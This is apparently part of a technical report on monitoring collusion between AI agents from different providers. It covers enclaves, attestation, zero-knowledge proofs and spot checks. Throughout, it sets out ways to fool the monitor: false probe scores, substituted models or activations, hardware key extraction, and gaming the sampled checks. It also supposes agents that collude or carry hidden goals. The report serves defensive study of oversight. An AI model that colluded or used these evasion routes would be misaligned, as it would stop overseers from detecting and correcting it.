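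An alarm about a single order is a yes-or-no answer, and the standard way to make such an answer private is to flip it with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At $\varepsilon = 4$, which gives fairly weak privacy, this flips 1.8% of answers. Agyemang and colleagues use the same formula to decide how often to replace a word in a prompt.

In the earlier example with 10,000 orders, ten of them corrupt, the detector caught five and raised about 100 false alarms. Flipping 1.8% of its answers would raise false alarms to about 276, and reviewers would have to check about 56 orders for each corrupt one they found, up from 21. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the procedure would flip 27% of answers, and the alarms would be useless. If the monitor reported after every round instead of once per order, the privacy loss would also add up over the rounds.

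Differential privacy limits how much the result can depend on any one record, but an alarm is useful only if it depends strongly on one order. A better detector wouldn't remove this conflict. The providers could reasonably use differential privacy for monthly statistics but not for alarms.

### Secret inputs can still be false

Suppose Provider A wants to avoid embarrassment and enters −438 in every round instead of 916. The shares still add up correctly, but the total is 184 per round instead of 1,538, so the alarm goes off in round 26 instead of round 3, long after most orders would be finished.

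The parties could have the protocol reject impossible numbers. With p-values based on 1,000 honest messages, every genuine number must lie between −693 and 2,761. The check would stop a provider from setting off the alarm by entering a million, but it would accept −438 because that is an ordinary value.

Homomorphic encryption, too, provides confidentiality but does not by itself guarantee a correct result, as Jayashankar and colleagues state. Luo and colleagues note that a dishonest audit service could return a validly encrypted false score. Most of the systems described here assume that every party follows the protocol but may try to learn the others' data. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a party did a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs, but they require more computation.

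Secrecy also makes false reports harder to notice. If the manufacturer received A's scores directly, it might wonder why they never rose, even on orders that later turned out to be corrupt. When it receives only the group's alarm, it has no record of A's scores to check.

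## Running the monitor in trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can keep Provider A's score secret, as encryption does, and can also provide evidence that A computed it honestly. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the chip encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when using it in a computation.

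Inside the chip, the program works on ordinary numbers, so it runs at close to normal speed and can apply thresholds and find maxima as easily as it adds. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software is running in the enclave. A can use the attestation to check the program that will receive its score, and the manufacturer may be able to use it to check the probe that produced the score.

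### From start-up to alarm

Suppose the manufacturer, A and B want an enclave to multiply their e-values and raise an alarm when the running product reaches 100. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe attestation in a system for testing AI models. The same steps would work for the joint monitor:

1. The machine measures its software as it starts. Each layer, from the firmware up to the combining program, computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
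2. The chip signs a report listing the hashes, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The chip maker publishes certificates for these keys, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The report also includes a random number from the party that asked for it, which shows that the report is new, and a public key that the enclave created at start-up.
3. Each party checks the report. If the hashes match the software it agreed to, it encrypts its e-value with the enclave's public key and sends it. A provider that had stored an encrypted model in the enclave would release the decryption key at this point.
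4. The enclave decrypts the e-values, multiplies them and updates the running product.
5. The program sends out only what the parties agreed to reveal, which here is one bit per round: alarm or no alarm. When the order is finished, it deletes the numbers.

A hash is useful only if the parties know which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer's source code to be public and to produce exactly the same hash whenever anyone builds it. The exception is the chip's firmware, which is closed source, so the parties have to trust Intel or AMD for it, as they already do for the signature.

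The software must also have no other way in or out. If an administrator could log in remotely, they could change the program after the chip had signed its report. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which avoids slowing down later requests but means the report would not reveal a later change.

Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer this. It computes at full speed on unencrypted data in its own memory and encrypts whatever travels between it and the main processor. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that the GPU still depends on an Intel or AMD enclave on the main processor. A flaw in that enclave can therefore undermine the GPU's protection.

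### Three layouts for the purchasing workflow

The most capable monitor would run in the same enclave as all three models, which in practice would be a protected cluster of machines. The monitor could make full use of the models' raw activations without those activations leaving the cluster.

But A and B would have to send their weights to machines that at least one of them does not control. The RUSI task force's high rating for model theft fits this case, though it seemed too strict for sharing activations alone. Size is also a problem, since the compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 terabytes and would fill 18 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, before counting working memory. The models also may not run on the same chips. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing in October 2025.

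With linked enclaves, each provider runs its model and an agreed probe in its own enclave and sends the scores to a small shared enclave, which checks the provider's attestation before accepting a score. To enter −438 instead of 916, as in the earlier example, A would have to alter the probe or the software around it, and the hashes would no longer match. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that already does part of this by running a language model in an enclave and publishing a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt.

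A could still cheat by running the agreed setup on harmless text while serving the manufacturer from a different machine. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that would prevent this, in which an enclave signs a record that ties each response to the prompt and the model that produced it. If A's enclave signed each message together with its score, the manufacturer could reject any message without a valid signature.

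Forough and colleagues list attestation across long chains of agents as an open problem, and find that multi-agent coordination is the least studied area of enclave research. The purchasing workflow is a fairly easy case because three enclaves report to one shared enclave, and none has to attest to another's integrity.

The cheapest layout is a scores-only enclave. The models run on the providers' ordinary machines, and only the final calculation runs in the enclave, which doesn't need a GPU. A and B can check that the combining program reveals nothing except the alarm. But the attestation does not cover their probes, so A could enter −438 again.

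| | Single enclave | Linked enclaves | Scores-only enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where A's and B's models run | In the shared enclave | In each provider's own enclave | On each provider's ordinary machines |
| What the joint monitor can use | All activations | Scores, or compressed activations | Scores |
| Can the manufacturer check which probe ran? | Yes | Yes, unless a provider tampers with its hardware | No |
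| Whom A and B must trust | The chip makers and the enclave's host, with their weights | The chip makers and the shared enclave's host, with their scores | The chip makers and the enclave's host, with their scores |
| Whom the manufacturer must trust | The chip makers and the enclave's host | The chip makers, the shared enclave's host, and A and B not to tamper with their own machines | The chip makers, the enclave's host, and A and B to report true scores |

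In every layout, the parties also have to trust whoever reviewed the software, unless they review it themselves.

Secret sharing does the same job as the scores-only enclave without depending on a chip maker. It also never puts all the scores on one machine, whereas someone who breaks into an enclave gets them all at once. The enclave is easier to program, especially for complicated rules, but for a simple sum, relying on the chip maker brings little benefit. The main reason to use trusted hardware for joint monitoring is to check the probes, and that requires one of the other two layouts.

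### Testing a model that the tester cannot see

The pilots so far have mostly addressed a simpler problem, in which an evaluator has secret test questions and a provider has a secret model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used no secret material. The small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

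Each side first shared a made-up version of its data or model, so a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real one. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transfer and computation took 71 seconds, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. A joint monitor would need this kind of approval once for each version of its software, not for every order, so half an hour would be a small burden, though a review with real secrets at stake would probably take much longer.

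*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that Google DeepMind had run the first test with real secrets on both sides, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model on prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered hazards such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

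The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, with an Intel enclave on the main processor and OpenMined's software handling approvals. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and graded them.

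In the pilot described in the technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues, the evaluators sent prompts to Gemini and judged its answers, as they could have done through an ordinary interface, except that they did not show Google the prompts. The report describes no access to Gemini's internals, so the pilot is evidence that a provider will load a proprietary model into an enclave for an outsider's benefit, but not evidence about white-box monitoring. The report also gives no scores or running times, and its figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from NVIDIA.

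The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. The original plan allowed each side to hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. This would suit a joint monitor, since A will not want B to read the code that runs its model. But Gemini's software relied on proprietary components that were too hard to replace, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected or checked against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also operated the cloud and the services that signed and verified the attestation reports. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys.

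Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. A joint monitor would make both harder, because it adds a second provider that competes with the first.

### Reading activations in an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has come closer to white-box monitoring. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, co-author of the earlier proposal on secure access for outside evaluators, led its work on reading activations from GLM-5.1 in an enclave. This open-weight model has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight H200 GPUs. The available figures come from McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work at Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in showing that it performs well.

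Turning on the enclave's protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in normal use, and by 33.4% when software was also copying out its activations. Most of the difference comes from losing a GPU optimisation. Producing one token takes hundreds of small operations, and the main processor normally records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. The software that copies activations cannot run during a replay, so the main processor has to send each operation separately over the encrypted link to the GPU.

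McCann-Sayles and Verma isolated this effect in a second test configuration:

| How the model ran | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded operations | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Issuing operations one at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Issuing operations one at a time and copying activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Reading activations in the enclave took almost five times as long as normal unprotected use (2.168 seconds compared with 0.445), and most of that slowdown occurs even without an enclave. Copying the activations adds only a few percentage points, but this understates the total slowdown because it comes from comparing two setups that are both slow.

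A joint monitor should be able to avoid most of this overhead. The software in this test was a general research tool, and McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the replay only for the layers being read. A fixed linear probe needs even less. Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse barely slowed its model, but the probe ran outside an enclave. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for a production probe inside an enclave.

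Estimates of the basic overhead vary with the hardware. Forough and colleagues cite a loss of 4% to 8% of throughput on H100s. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports a further single-digit percentage overhead from attestation and secure connections in a test with Llama-3 8B. NVIDIA promises "nearly identical throughput" in its technical brief for the newer Blackwell generation, but Tinfoil (2026) found no public measurements to support this before it published its own.

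Phala's *The Serialized Bridge* reports much larger losses on Blackwell. On the B300, the loss was 13% to 22% for ordinary models and up to 25% for models that use only some of their weights for each token. The GPU was faster than its predecessors but the encrypted link to the main processor was not, so the link took up a larger share of the time. Changes to the serving software cut the losses to single digits. A provider could therefore plan for an overhead of 5% to 10% if its engineers tune the software, and perhaps 25% if they don't.

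These losses are small compared with those of earlier enclaves. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU, and tested it with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, versus 202 on an ordinary GPU. At the slower rate, a 1,000-token message would take about nine minutes.

Using the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much. They report a ratio of 21.7, but their price table shows that this figure is for the same type of processor without an enclave. Nearly all of the extra cost came from avoiding GPUs, which the H100 and its successors make unnecessary.

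None of these pilots put two providers' proprietary models under one monitor, and no published project appears to have done so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a general gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* reaches a similar conclusion about white-box access. It describes the hardware as ready for production, but the interface for reading a model's internals is still only a design.

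### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat nearly all current server enclaves. The attack used less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment, while earlier work had put the price of such an attack at around $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With these keys, they could sign a valid report for any software on any machine, even if it ran without protection.

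The attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU protection, because that protection depends on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running a language-model application outside any enclave. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected machine, despite a feature AMD had added to block similar attacks.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that its product is still not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had no plans for a fix and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack in practice. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix the weakness in existing chips with a software update. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, still lists no planned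 firmware update from AMD.

The makers' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers. A bank that rents a protected machine mostly worries about hackers, other customers and the occasional dishonest administrator, and relies on the cloud company to guard the building. With linked enclaves, however, Provider A may own the building and employ everyone in it, and the manufacturer wants the enclave to stop A from misreporting.

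A could use a key from one of its own chips to sign a report listing the agreed probe, then run something else and send −438 in every round. The shared enclave would accept the report. A large company might well decide against this, because it would need staff who were willing to do it and keep quiet, just to avoid an embarrassing alarm. But the manufacturer would then be relying on A's caution instead of on the hardware.

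With a single enclave, the hardware's weakness puts the providers at risk instead. A host with a forged report could trick A into releasing the key to its weights to an unprotected machine. Those weights would be worth far more to an attacker than a month of probe scores. A and B therefore have good reason to refuse a single enclave unless they trust the host's physical security as much as their own.

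Some attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a software attack on AMD's enclaves in 2023, attacks on Intel's in 2024, and a flaw that Google found in AMD's chip-level code in 2025. Protecting only part of a model to save time is also risky. Forough and colleagues describe a 2026 attack that targeted a widely used shortcut of this kind and recovered the weights of a LLaMA-3 8B model in about six minutes.

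### Mistakes in the software around the enclave

A joint monitor would also depend on code that its builders write themselves, and even a well-funded team can make many mistakes in such code. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, covers a Meta system that uses AMD and NVIDIA enclaves to summarise encrypted messages. The firm found 28 issues before launch, eight of them serious. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

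One serious problem was that the system loaded some configuration settings after computing its hashes. An insider could have used those settings to run malicious code while the attestation still looked valid. A joint monitor could easily have the same flaw. If the combining program read its alarm threshold from a file that the hashes did not cover, the host could raise the threshold from 100 to a million, and the alarm would almost never go off. The hashes also need to cover the providers' calibration scores and probe weights, since changing either would alter every p-value.

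Trail of Bits also found that someone who broke into one enclave could have saved its report and reused it indefinitely, because nothing in the report showed when it was made. The system also accepted the security update information the firmware supplied without checking it against AMD's signed certificate. Meta fixed both problems. Trail of Bits regards the problems as implementation errors, not flaws in the idea of an enclave, but expects other teams to repeat them.

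The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, is more sceptical. It considers the technology useful as an additional layer of defence, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It also finds enclaves very difficult to use securely and notes that they lack security certifications. ANSSI published the paper eleven days before Intel's notice about TEE.fail.

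### Who should host the enclaves

ANSSI advises anyone who cannot trust the operator of a shared machine to use dedicated hardware. This advice is hard to follow in joint monitoring because the parties distrust different operators. A would feel safest running its model on its own machines, but the manufacturer would learn most if the model ran on machines that A cannot access.

The obvious compromise is for A to rent servers from a cloud company that neither provider owns. The cloud company's staff would control physical access, so A would need their help to attack the hardware. Chuang and colleagues describe two checks that would support this arrangement. Users can require proof that a chip is in a known data centre, or keep a list of approved chips and refuse reports from all others. Both checks move some of the manufacturer's trust from A to the cloud company.

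For some providers this would be a small change. Anthropic had partnerships with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft by November 2025, according to elsiejang1. A company that runs its models in its own data centres, as Google does, would have to place a copy of its model in someone else's building. It may well refuse, for the same reasons it would refuse a single enclave.

The shared enclave is easier to place because it holds only scores. The parties could run it twice, once on an Intel machine and once on an AMD machine at another site, and act on an alarm from either. Schnabl and colleagues observe that using several kinds of TEE makes a result harder to falsify but exposes the data if any one of them fails. This tradeoff is worthwhile for scores because leaking them does limited damage, though it would not be for weights.

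If A insists on using its own machines, linked enclaves are still better than unverified scores. To send a false score, A would have to tamper with a server or find a flaw in the software, not just enter a different number. An overhead of 5% to 10% seems reasonable for that protection. A manufacturer that expects A to cheat would still need evidence that does not depend on A's hardware, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

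## Checking that each provider ran the agreed monitor

When Provider A sends the manufacturer a score, it is implicitly making four claims, and any of them could be false.

| Claim | How A could break it |
|---|---|
| The agreed model wrote this message | A cheaper model wrote it, or one with a hidden goal |
| The activations came from that run | A ran the agreed model on harmless text and used those activations |
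| The agreed probe turned the activations into a score | A used an old probe, or one whose weights are all zero |
| A reported that score | A sent −438 instead of 916 |

The linked enclaves described earlier can cover all four claims, unless A tampers with its own machines. Other methods don't depend on A's hardware, but most cover only some of the claims.

### How a zero-knowledge proof would work

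A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, A would use one to prove to the manufacturer that a score is correct without revealing the activations or the probe.

A first publishes commitments. A commitment is a short string, typically a hash of some data mixed with a random number. Nobody can work out the data from it, and A can't later produce different data that match it. A commits to the probe when the parties agree on it, and to the activations each time its model writes a message. It then proves that it knows a probe $(w, b)$ and activations $h$ that match the two commitments and satisfy

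$$w \cdot h + b = s,$$

where $s$ is the score it reported.

Software makes this calculation checkable by turning it into equations between whole numbers and encoding them as polynomials. If any step is wrong, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so comparing them at one random point almost always exposes the error. With a degree of one million and $2^{124}$ points to choose from, a false claim would pass less than once in $10^{30}$ attempts. A also adds random numbers to the polynomials, so the values at the test point reveal nothing about $w$ or $h$.

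The proof could also cover the p-value if A commits to its calibration scores in advance. If the parties combine their scores under encryption, A can prove the statement about a committed score instead of a public one, which keeps the score secret.

### Proving only the probe

The closest published example is by Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*. Their monitor checks whether a model's answer follows from the documents it was given, which is a different problem from collusion. It averages the activations for the eight most informative words of the answer into a vector $a$, represents the documents as a vector $d$ of the same length, and measures the distance between them:

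$$D = \sqrt{(a-d)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a-d)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which the two vectors rarely differ. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the answer.

LatentAudit reached an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o, used as a judge, reached 0.948 but took about 5.3 seconds per answer, compared with 0.77 milliseconds for LatentAudit. Proving the result took another 11.2 milliseconds. Rounding the numbers to 16 bits so that the proof could handle them barely changed the AUROC.

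The proof covers only the distance test. The activations are a hidden input, and the proof does not show that they were computed from the text. Provider A could therefore use activations from another model, or from a harmless conversation, and still produce a valid proof.

The matrix is also a hidden input, and the two constraints that Yu and colleagues describe do not require it to match an agreed one. A matrix of zeros would give every answer a distance of zero, so every answer would pass. A joint monitor could prevent this if A had to commit to the probe beforehand. The proof would then cover the last two claims in the table, but the manufacturer would still have to trust A on the first two.

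### Proving the whole inference

The proof has to include the model itself to cover the first two claims. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) does this one layer at a time. The provider commits to the model's weights and to the activations after each layer, then proves separately for each layer that the committed weights turn one set of activations into the next. Together, these proofs connect the prompt to the answer. A probe's proof could use the commitment for the layer the probe reads, which would fill the gap in LatentAudit.

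NanoZK is still far from handling a model as large as the manufacturer's. Wang measured complete layers with up to 128 activations per token, which took 94 seconds each on a CPU. GPT-2 small has 768 activations per token, and Wang projects that it would take about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or 14 minutes for all 12 layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token and 32 layers.

Wang's timings also make LatentAudit's 11.2 milliseconds look optimistic. For Llama-3-8B, the matrix in the distance test has about 16.8 million entries, while a NanoZK circuit with about 131,000 rows takes 6.3 seconds to prove on a CPU. A linear probe on 4,096 activations needs only 4,096 multiplications, so its proof should take about a second even at NanoZK's speed.

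Other systems have become much faster. In November 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, put the time for a proof at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of Llama 2's size. A year later, in *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of the larger Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents.

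An order with ten 1,000-token messages would fit within Sable's longest test, which covered 16,384 tokens and took 398 seconds. At the same GPU price, proving all 10,000 of the manufacturer's monthly orders would cost about $2,800 for one agent. That may be affordable for an agent that negotiates large contracts.

However, Sable is meant for open-weight models because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and the manufacturer would reach that number in two months.

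Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret. Solberg reports that it handles 111 tokens per second on one H100 when running Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that its proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to read the same text. But FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one generated token, so it can't yet cover a long negotiation.

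Sable and FlashProve both generate proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, whose results vary slightly with the order in which the hardware adds them. Sable's version agrees with the original model on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Provider A would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers. Otherwise, the proof would cover slightly different activations from the ones that produced the real message.

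Song's own design avoids this by checking random samples of the original floating-point calculation, with an allowance for rounding. Its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation, because it is meant to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model. A probe is a tiny part of the computation, so a false score would usually go undetected. A joint monitor using this design would have to require proof of the probe step every time and sample only the rest.

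A proof of the whole inference also depends on which weights A committed to. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof shows that an output is consistent with the committed weights, but not that the provider did as much computation as the advertised model implies. Someone the manufacturer trusts would still have to confirm that the committed weights belong to the model A agreed to use.

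### Re-running the model

Anyone with the weights can check A's work by running the conversation through the model again. The checker already has the full text, so it can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is typically three to five times faster.

The two runs won't match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with randomness in word choice turned off, produced 80 different outputs. A checker therefore needs a comparison that tolerates small numerical differences but still detects a different model.

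*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest activations, which rounding affects least. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes them and accepts the run if the differences are small enough. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, and it raised no false alarms when the provider and checker used different GPUs.

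Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the activations by a random matrix known to both the provider and the checker, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few. The checker does the same and measures the distance between the two results. Using two tokens, the method detected a model compressed to four bits per weight, with an AUROC above 0.999. In one of the harder tests, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy that TOPLOC reached with 32.

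For joint monitoring, the checker can also apply the agreed probe to the recomputed activations and compare the result with the score A reported. This checks the last three claims directly.

The first claim is harder to check. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a matching fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A could let a model with a hidden goal write the message, then run the agreed model over the finished text and report the score from that run. This wouldn't save A any money, but it would hide the model that the manufacturer most wants to monitor.

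Their other method, Token-DiFR, addresses this by fixing the random seed used to choose tokens. With the same seed, an honest provider and the checker choose the same token more than 98% of the time, so the checker can detect text from another model. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to detect the four-bit model. Token-DiFR and a recomputed score together would cover all four claims.

The main obstacle is that the checker needs the model's weights, and the manufacturer has weights only for its record-keeping agent. The checker also needs any hidden instructions and reasoning text that provider A keeps from the manufacturer. For A's model, the checker would therefore have to be either an outside auditor that A trusts with its weights or a system inside A.

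Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate verification server within the provider's infrastructure. This would expose a hacked or faulty server, but not a provider that had decided to cheat. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the check in an enclave at the provider. The model runs at full speed outside the enclave while the provider records commitments to the activations between blocks of layers. The customer later picks blocks at random, and the enclave recomputes only those and returns the result. The weights never leave the provider, but the enclave is still vulnerable to physical attack.

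### Commitments and random spot checks

The manufacturer doesn't need to check every message. A can commit to the activations and score for each one as it goes along, and the manufacturer can later choose a few to check. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method for committing to activations adds only 0.97% overhead to running a Llama 2 model. On their own, commitments only stop A from changing its records afterwards, and A can still commit to false numbers.

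Suppose A misreports 1% of its messages, and each check reliably exposes a false report. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen checks include at least one false report is $1 - 0.99^n$. For this to reach 95%,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so the manufacturer needs 299 checks. The number is almost the same whether A sends 100,000 messages a month or ten million. If each conversation is at most 10,000 tokens long, a checker with the weights would have to read at most three million tokens a month. For an open-weight model, proving the sampled conversations at Sable's speed would take about 33 hours of GPU time and cost about $83, instead of $2,800 for every order.

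A provider that lies only when it matters is harder to catch. In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 orders were corrupt. If A falsified only the 100 messages in those orders, out of 100,000 messages in total, the manufacturer would need to check almost 3,000 messages at random for a 95% chance of finding one. It would do better to check every message in its largest orders and in any orders that later look suspicious, and to check a random sample of the rest.

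Checks that cover only part of the model's computation catch much less. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last and three chosen at random. If one of the other chunks was false, it had a 1.9% chance of being selected. If 1% of A's messages each had one such chunk, the manufacturer would need about 16,000 of these checks, compared with 299 that covered the whole computation. One partial proof took 21 minutes, so re-running the whole conversation is far better where a trusted party has the weights.

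In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduce the provider's work in these checks from minutes to milliseconds. Their verifier starts at one output and checks that it follows from the activations feeding into it. It then picks one of those activations at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the input. The guarantee is weaker than a full proof's because the method is mainly meant to detect a substantially different model. The provider also has to reveal some activations and weights.

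A must also commit before it learns which messages the manufacturer will check, or it could be honest about only those. It must not control the selection either. Some systems save a round of communication by deriving the selection from a hash of the provider's own commitments, but Lim and Yong showed that the provider can then keep changing its commitments until the selection misses the false ones. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, so a provider that would otherwise have a 95% chance of being caught would need about 20 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second.

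The manufacturer should therefore draw a fresh random number after A's commitments arrive. It should accept only one commitment per message and count a refusal to answer as a failed check, since A might otherwise stay silent whenever the selection is unfavorable to it. A must also store the activations it committed to, because a second run would give slightly different numbers that no longer match the hash. Storing them for one token per message takes 1.6 GB a month, as calculated earlier.

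### Testing with staged orders

The manufacturer can also test A without cryptography, by staging orders in which it has told its agents to collude. If the agreed probe catches 86% of such attempts, as Mohsin and Rahman's did in experiments, an honest provider would miss five in a row about once in 19,000 tests. A provider that sent −438 every time would miss all five.

A must not be able to tell the staged orders from real ones, or it could run the probe properly only on the staged ones. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor acts like an ordinary customer until the answers arrive, then identifies itself and demands a proof. The manufacturer could do the same, as long as A has agreed to staged orders in general.

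The staged orders also need to change regularly. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that many cryptographic schemes certify a model's behaviour only on a fixed audit set, which does not guarantee the same behaviour in use.

For closed models, the most practical combination today is to have A commit to every score, let an auditor that A trusts re-run about 300 random messages a month, and add some staged orders. The table shows which of the four claims each method covers.

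| Method | Right model wrote the message | Activations from that run | Agreed probe | True score reported | Cost | Whom the manufacturer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested enclave with model and probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5% to 10% slower if well tuned | The chip makers, and A not to tamper with its hardware |
| Proof of the probe only | No | No | Yes, if A committed to the probe | Yes | 11 ms in LatentAudit; perhaps a second for a linear probe | A, for the model and activations |
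| Proof of the whole inference and the probe | Yes, for the whole-number version | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 40 to 90 times the cost of running the model | Whoever confirms which weights A committed to |
| Re-running the model and probe | Only with a shared random seed | Yes | Yes | Yes | One extra reading of each conversation checked | The checker, which needs A's weights |
| Commitments only | No | No | No | No | About 1% more computation | A |
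| Commitments with random checks | As for the type of check used | As for the type of check used | As for the type of check used | As for the type of check used | About 300 checks to catch 1% misreporting | The checker; the manufacturer can draw the sample itself |
| Staged orders | No | No | Indirectly | Indirectly | A few staged orders a month | A not to recognise them |

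## Specifying a common monitoring interface

Before running any of these checks, the manufacturer must agree with Providers A and B on what a score means, which message it belongs to and what evidence comes with it. Current agent standards don't specify this. The two closest, OpenTelemetry and the Model Context Protocol, have no field for signals from inside a model, but they already provide much of the information that must accompany a score, such as labels for agents and conversations.

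### What current standards carry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software keeps of its own operations. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes a record can have when the software uses a generative model. These attributes identify the agent, the conversation and the model that replied, and they can include the messages. None of them describes the model's activations, and the closest is a count of the tokens the model used for reasoning.

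The list does have room for scores. A record can hold the name of an evaluation, a number, a label and an explanation, for example a score of 4.0 for relevance. Provider A could already use these fields to report a probe's p-value. But the standard does not define a scale, and according to its notes, a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. Providers A and B could therefore both comply and still send numbers that the manufacturer cannot combine.

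The format may also change. An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives the agent attributes the status "Development". In May, OpenTelemetry (2026) set up a separate repository for the generative AI attributes. The repository still had no official release on 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

AGNTCY's *Evaluation* describes a layer that computes quality, reliability and safety measures for multi-agent systems from OpenTelemetry data. The layer uses records of what the agents did, but a joint monitor could collect scores for their internal states in the same way.

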